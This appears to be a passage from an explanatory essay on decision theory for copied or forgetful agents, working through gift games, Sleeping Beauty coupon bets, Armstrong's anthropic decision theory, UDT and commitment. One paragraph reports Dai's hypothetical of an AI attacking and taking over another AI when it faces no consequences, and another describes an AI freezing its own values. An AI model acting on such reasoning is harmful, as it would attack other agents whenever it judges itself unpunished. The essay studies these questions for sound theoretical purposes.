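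Even approximating the best joint policy is hard. With payoffs on a fixed scale, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where some policy reaches a target from problems where every policy misses it by a certain fixed margin. Finding a policy that is approximately ratifiable for CDT with thirding is much easier, because the agent can start from any policy and make small improvements until none remain. Copies that reason separately compare a policy only with its neighbours, which makes their problem easier but means they can settle on a policy that is worse than the best joint one.

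Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems, some with more than ten million decision points and outcomes. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished on only about 28% of them. Whenever it finished on the problems they report in detail, the methods that improve a policy in small steps had found an equally good one, usually in far less time. But in three randomly generated problems, the commercial program ran out of time after finding policies about 5% better than those methods typically reached. They also built a problem that can be adjusted so that the small-step methods stop at a policy worse than the best by any chosen factor.

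Some kinds of forgetting make the best policy easier to compute. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* describes a class of games where a player loses information only by forgetting its own earlier acts and can quickly compute its best policy against fixed opponents. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this result to a larger class.

Someone who can't compute the best policy might instead try to make the problem easier by giving the copies more information. Berker and colleagues consider how a designer who can restore only a limited amount of an agent's memory should choose the part that helps most. The choice is obvious for the driver, but in general it is NP-hard, even for a designer who can instantly find the best policy for any given amount of memory.

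## Should a selfish copy keep to the joint policy once it knows which copy it is?

Copies that share a goal may fail to find the best joint policy, but they will all want to follow it if someone points it out. Copies that each care only about their own money may not want to follow it, because reading their numbers can make their interests conflict even if they still reason in exactly the same way.

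### Two gift games

In the first game, each of two numbered copies can pay $10, and if it does, the experimenter gives the other copy $30. Let r be the probability that the other copy gives if this one gives, and s the probability that it gives if this one doesn't. To a selfish EDT copy, giving is worth 30r − 10 and keeping the money is worth 30s. Since Δ = r − s, giving is better by

30Δ − 10,

so the copy gives if Δ is above 1/3. A selfish CDT copy never gives, because its own payment has no effect on what it receives. The numbers on the walls matter only if they lower Δ, since each copy can gain from the other's gift whatever its own number is. If Δ is still 0.8 after the copies read them, giving is better by $14.

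In the second game, only copy 1 can give. This is the earlier plan that took $10 from room 1 and gave $30 to room 2, except that copy 1 now decides whether to carry it out. The policy has an expected value of $10 for each copy before they read their numbers, but once copy 1 has read its own, giving just loses it $10. Copy 2 has no decision to make, so copy 1's choice can't be evidence that copy 2 will give in return. Copy 1 gains nothing by giving, even if it is certain that copy 2 would have given in its place.

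To see what the number changes, suppose the copies have to decide a moment earlier. Each says, before reading its number, whether it will give if it turns out to be copy 1, and the experimenter acts only on copy 1's answer. An EDT copy has an even chance of being the one that pays $10. It has an even chance of being copy 2, and then it gets $30 if the other copy said yes. Saying yes is better by

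½ × 30Δ − ½ × 10 = 15Δ − 5,

which is again positive when Δ is above 1/3. So correlation is enough to make selfish copies agree to the gift, as long as neither knows its number. Learning the number takes away copy 1's chance of being the copy that benefits, and it would do so even if the two were certain to think alike.

A selfish CDT copy would say no even before reading its number. If it is copy 1, saying yes costs it $10, and if it is copy 2, its answer has no effect, so saying yes has an expected value of −$5. To secure the gift, a CDT agent would have to bind both copies to saying yes before the machine makes the second one.

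### Correlation, shared values and commitment

Copies can have at least three reasons to coordinate. These reasons are easy to confuse in the twins' dilemma, because each can lead to cooperation, but the gift games separate them.

| Copy 1's reason for giving | Value of giving in the first game | Value of giving in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| None: it is selfish, and the choices are independent | −$10 | −$10 |
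| Correlation: it is selfish, but sure that the copies match | +$20 | −$10 |
| Shared values: it cares equally about both copies' money | +$20 | +$20 |
| Commitment: it bound both copies beforehand | +$20 for each copy | +$10 for each copy |

The last row shows values as judged before either copy knows its number. The choices in the third row are assumed to be independent, so in both games a copy that cares about the total gives, even if it follows CDT.

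Partial concern can be enough. If copy 1 values each of the other copy's dollars at w of its own, giving in the second game is worth 30w − 10, so it gives if w is above 1/3. In the first game, concern and correlation add up. Giving there is worth

30Δ − 10 + w(30 − 10Δ).

The last term is what the other copy gains from the gift, minus what it pays if it is more likely to give in return. When Δ and w are both 0.2, neither alone would be enough to make giving worthwhile, but together they make it worth $1.60.

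In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a commenter struggled to say precisely how agents that cooperate because they care about one another differ from agents that cooperate because they have the right decision theory. Dai answered with a case that has the same structure as the second gift game. Suppose an AI can decide on its own whether to attack and take over another AI that follows the same theory, with no bad consequences for itself. If it cooperates with such agents only because their decisions are correlated, it will attack. Dai allowed that it might hold back because its decision was correlated with those of AIs that could attack *it* in other situations, but he thought this was still not the same as caring about them.

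The commenter responded with an example of commitment. An agent has just woken up and hasn't yet seen the world or its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope in front of it. Before opening the envelope, it could commit to cooperating with every agent that ever wakes up in the same position. If it later had the chance to kill one of those agents in its sleep for five dollars, the commitment would stop it. This is the second gift game with a much larger group of copies, and it works only if the agent commits before it looks.

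### Would a selfish agent choose to stay selfish?

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it wouldn't want to change its values or its way of making decisions, given the chance. Dai claims that agents with indexical values aren't reflectively consistent. In a simple example from the discussion of his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The egoist expects to become either copy with equal probability, so it values the first option at ½ and the second at 1. But if the copy that chooses is also an egoist, it will take the single unit. The original egoist would therefore like to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

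This can happen even if the copy reasons correctly, because the word "me" in the egoist's values will refer to somebody else once the copy reads its number. Armstrong compares this to two nationalists who both believe "my country, right or wrong" but have opposing preferences because they live in different countries.

In the post, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that tries to maximize the reward signal it receives. The second has values that include a detailed description of one particular individual, fixed when the agent is built. The third starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. In the second gift game, this third agent cares about both copies until it reads "1", then stops caring about the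 copy that read "2".

Dai says that agents of the first and third kinds aren't reflectively consistent. He tests them with a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for some money. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the agent wants to be someone who pays. After tails, an agent that cares only about what it now perceives, or only about people who also saw tails, refuses.

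The second design is consistent, but Dai doesn't think it describes humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One reader thought a description was unnecessary, because a person's values could point at whoever has them, just as a number stored in a computer can mark a position in one of that computer's files. The number picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same machine. This seems a good account of ordinary selfishness, but it also shows why copying causes trouble. If you duplicate the computer and its files, then edit one set, the same number will lead to different data on each machine.

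If humans are like the third kind of agent, it isn't clear what they should do about it. An AI of this kind would *freeze* its values. Judging by the values it had at the time, it would turn itself into an agent of the second kind that cared permanently about whomever it cared about then. A human might instead decide that letting observations change whom they cared about was a mistake, and *rewind* their values to an earlier point. Dai notes that someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all.

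The two remedies lead to different choices in the second gift game. If copy 1 freezes its values after reading its number, it keeps the $10 and never regrets it. If it rewinds to the evening before the copying, it gives. Both remedies make it consistent from then on, so consistency alone gives copy 1 no reason to prefer either one. Dai also mentions keeping a decision theory that looks irrational, because we might value having one that isn't too alien to us.

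### Unequal weights, fixed in advance

UDT avoids the inconsistency by leaving indexical values out. An agent using it ranks complete histories of the world, which include what happens to each copy but not which copy is "me". The agent can value its copies unequally, but it must fix their weights before it makes any observations and keep them afterwards.

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights an agent puts on copy 1's and copy 2's money. In the second gift game, the policy of giving is worth 30w₂ − 10w₁. An agent that values copy 1's dollars more than three times as highly as copy 2's will therefore refuse to give, and it is consistent in refusing.

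An agent that gives copy 1 a weight of 1 and copy 2 a weight of 0 can look selfish, but both of its copies care only about copy 1. If the experimenter changes the rules so that only copy 2 can give, copy 2 will pay its own $10 to get copy 1 $30. Two selfish copies would each put all the weight on themselves, which no single pair of fixed weights can represent.

One reader of Dai's list suggested a compromise in which an agent that doesn't know whether it is the original or a copy follows the original's interests. This is a fixed rule, so it avoids the consistency problem, and the reader thought it might still count as selfish in the everyday sense. Dai wasn't sure there is always a well-defined original. The reader answered that people usually have a past self they can call the original, and could follow whoever that self would have named as its successor. A duplicate that accepted this rule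 would still have to sacrifice itself for another, so it would be selfish only from the original's point of view.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study reflective consistency formally in *Understanding Trust*. They examine when agents keep their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

### How selfish and altruistic copies bet

Copies can also disagree with their earlier plans when no money passes between them. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, studies this with a version of Sleeping Beauty. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person after heads or two after tails, in separate, identical rooms. It offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most each person should pay for it?

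Armstrong uses only the coin's probabilities, the fact that the copies are identical, and what the copies value, without choosing between thirding and halfing. Suppose the coupon's price is x pounds. If the copies want the highest total, they count the tails result twice, since two of them buy the coupon. Buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so they pay up to £2/3. If they want the highest average per person, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so they pay up to £1/2. We would expect the same prices from a thirder and a halfer who each looked only at their own coupon, but here the difference comes entirely from what the copies value.

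Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because "selfish" can mean more than one thing when there are copies. Armstrong names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They are identical apart from their names, and after heads the machine creates one of them at random. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she doesn't care what happens if the machine creates Snow White alone. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty cares about whoever exists after heads, because that person has exactly her psychology. After tails, neither kind of Beauty cares about Snow White.

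| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she will pay | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that we can't settle the price by asking what the agent would have committed to before the coin landed, because nobody existed then. Armstrong avoids this problem for copies with shared values by assuming that it doesn't matter how a problem came about, so the copies can act as if an earlier Beauty had existed and made the commitment for them. But his principle of commitment doesn't apply when the future copies have different preferences, as selfish copies do.

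For selfish copies, he relies on a principle he calls *irrelevant inside details*. He calls the copies' decisions *linked* if some combinations can't occur, such as one identical copy buying the coupon while the other refuses. Under the principle, agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the set-up, the possible linked decisions and each agent's utility in every case are the same, and all the agents know this. The last column of the table has the same entries as the column for the average, so a psychologically selfish Beauty should pay up to £1/2. The expected value for a physically selfish Beauty is half that of someone who wants the highest total. Halving every utility doesn't change which option is best, so she should pay up to £2/3.

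A follower of CDT can object that counting only linked outcomes assumes EDT without saying so. Armstrong grants that the principle could look that way, but suggests thinking of it as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow. That is plausible for the coupons, because both copies pay the same price and collect the same prize. It is much less plausible for copy 1 in the second gift game, because that copy would only lose by the deal. Armstrong's principle seems to support refusing, because a selfish person who could pay $10 to give a stranger $30 would face the same possible decisions and payoffs as copy 1, and would keep the money.

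Learning its label can also make a selfish copy disagree with its own plan for the coupon. Suppose the person created after heads is always in room 1, the two created after tails are in rooms 1 and 2, and the machine offers a coupon only in room 1, for 40p. A psychologically selfish copy that doesn't know its room expects to pay 40p after heads, but after tails it has only an even chance of being offered the coupon. A policy of buying is worth ½ × (−40p) + ¼ × 60p = −5p, so it plans to refuse. If it then learns that it is in room 1 and cares only about the person there, buying is worth ½ × (−40p) + ½ × 60p = +10p. The value rises because the copy now counts only room 1's payoff after tails, instead of averaging over both rooms.

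Copies that want the highest total don't have this problem, since they value buying at ½ × (−40p) + ½ × 60p both before and after learning which room they are in. A physically selfish copy also keeps to its plan here, because it never cared about the half of the heads cases in which somebody else exists. It would still disagree with its double over a gift. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that could redefine it for themselves would have a motive to do so.

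The same distinction makes a famous objection to thirding somewhat less strange. Bostrom imagined a *presumptuous philosopher* who is almost certain that the universe is the larger of two possible sizes, just because the larger one would contain more people like him, and who offers to bet on this against strong experimental evidence. Suppose the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many such philosophers. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, since he wins only once if he is right. One who cares about the philosophers' total winnings will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the universe is large, all the other philosophers win too. Armstrong argues that the decisions of selfish and altruistic philosophers in a mixed group wouldn't be linked, because their different values would lead them to bet differently even if they believed they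 would bet alike.

### Anthropic decision theory for copies that differ

The coupon results apply to identical copies. To cover agents that differ, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and calls it *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the linking that both players choose alike is self-confirming, because if both believe it, each prefers to cooperate. The linking that they choose differently is not self-confirming, since believing it leads both to defect.

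An agent following Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility assuming that the linking holds, without using self-locating probabilities. In the first gift game, two such copies can accept the linking "either we both give or neither of us does". Each then compares gaining $20 with gaining nothing and gives, whatever number is on its wall. The second game has only one decision, so there is nothing to link.

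The theory doesn't require the agents to be identical. Armstrong imagines Beauties who care only about a common cause, each with an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. The linking "we will make the same decision" is self-confirming if the coupon costs less than £2/3, because both will buy it, or more than 5p above that, because both will refuse. In between, if they relied on the linking, a Beauty who likes the colour would buy and one who doesn't would refuse, making the linking false. So they can't rely on it at those prices, and neither buys.

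More than one linking can be self-confirming. For example, agents who believe CDT's assumption that each will choose as though their decisions were independent will behave that way. In the first gift game, both copies prefer the linking under which they give. But agents in different positions may prefer different linkings, and then they need a way to divide the gains. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair or agreed method for doing this. He presents the theory as a way to obtain certain gains and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

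He also asks whether an agent should accept a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. From a causal point of view, the agent should refuse. But if all the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want them to accept every brand they could get. Copies 1 and 2 have a common ancestor, and copy 1 knows what that ancestor would have wanted. The question is whether this gives copy 1 a reason to do it.

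### A commitment nobody made

If the agent bound its copies to the joint policy the evening before, copy 1 has no decision left to make. The dispute is about a copy 1 that nobody bound, but that can see its earlier self would have bound it if the idea had come up.

Vanessa Kosoy, the infra-Bayesian researcher who answered Dai's list of problems, thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so not doing so is irrational. She compares it to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people switch from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as the earlier reward gets close. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Kosoy treats both cases as disagreements between versions of one person. She says human psychology may really work this way, but rational agents should be able to resolve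 such disagreements by negotiating with themselves.

This works well for the first gift game, where each copy has something to offer the other. In the second, copy 2 has nothing to offer once copy 1 knows its number, so the negotiation has to take place earlier or be imaginary. The comparison with discounting is also weaker here, because the person who waits for the $110 will receive it, while copy 1 will never receive any of the $30.

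Dai objects that humans do seem to have indexical values, so a theory that assumes agents have none can't be used to guide them. He wasn't persuaded that Kosoy's work had settled the question. A reader of Dai's post on selfishness wondered whether people are really selfish, or whether they act on an unspoken and false belief that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If so, copy 1 would give once it corrected that belief.

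DiGiovanni makes the most direct case for keeping the money, although his *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is mainly about beliefs. He extends his answer to the Dutch books to counterfactual mugging. An agent that can commit beforehand should commit to paying, he argues, but one "born into" the problem should refuse. By the same reasoning, copy 1 can keep its $10 if it was never committed to the joint policy. He also takes a physical view of agents. He can use his own deliberation to predict what similar people will do without regarding them and himself as the same agent, and if a machine copied him, he would expect to have only one copy's experiences.

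The updateless answer is that copy 1 should judge the policy of giving, which was worth $10 to it before it read its number. If 1,000 pairs of copies play the second game and give, they average $10 each, while pairs that refuse get nothing. This resembles the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT in Newcomb's problem, where people who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars. But in the gift game the argument depends on whom we compare, because every copy 1 that gives ends up $10 poorer than every copy 1 that refuses. The average is a good reason to give if a copy doesn't know its number or cares about both copies, but a selfish copy 1 that has read its number meets neither condition.

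In some cases, an agent does benefit from keeping its own commitment. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes after seeing the contents, and since the predictor foresees this, they usually find only the thousand dollars. An EDT agent that can bind itself before looking will commit to taking one box, and will usually find the million there. Looking into the boxes is like reading the number on the wall, because it removes the agent's reason to care about the correlation. But here the agent that gives up the thousand is also the one that receives the million.

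Meacham also examines the *Binding Principle*, his name for a general defence of agents that do badly because they can't commit, which he finds in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. It holds that counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve within two minutes. She values the whole apple at 1, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will lose 10 by being expelled from Eden. Taking one more piece always makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

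Meacham argues that we should reject the principle. If he is right, Eve's result counts against the theory that led her to it, and her inability to commit is no excuse. But a selfish copy 1 doesn't need that excuse, because it keeps its $10 and has nothing to regret by its own standards, whereas Eve ends up worse off by the standards she had at every step. Only copy 1's earlier self, or copy 2, has grounds for complaint. To show that copy 1 is irrational, we would need a reason why it should still count its earlier self's interests as its own.

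Dai offered DiGiovanni a possible reason. Agents that foresee this kind of conflict will change themselves if they can, so most of the agents that ever exist will probably descend from ones that gave up both updating and indexical values. Dai finds it odd that almost nobody will have indexical values if having them is correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents behave as they do because their predecessors bound them, and "I just am not bound by any such predecessors". The reply seems right on this point, because many agents having a value shows that it spreads, and copy 1 can accept that without sharing the value.

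The problem of how far back to go arises for values, as it did for beliefs. Copy 1's self of the evening before would want it to give to copy 2. If copy 1 goes back further, to the agent with the sealed envelope, it may also owe something to strangers, and if it goes back as far as Dai's rewinding allows, it has no selfish interests left. Someone who accepts one of these hypothetical promises needs a reason to go back no further.

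Dai doubts that a decision theory can supply that reason for a human being. He says a person's conscious mind runs on ideas, including philosophical ones for people who like philosophy, rather than on a fixed algorithm with a well-defined utility function, so we can't settle the matter by working out what their decision theory recommends. DiGiovanni agrees completely but doesn't see why this should count against his own view.
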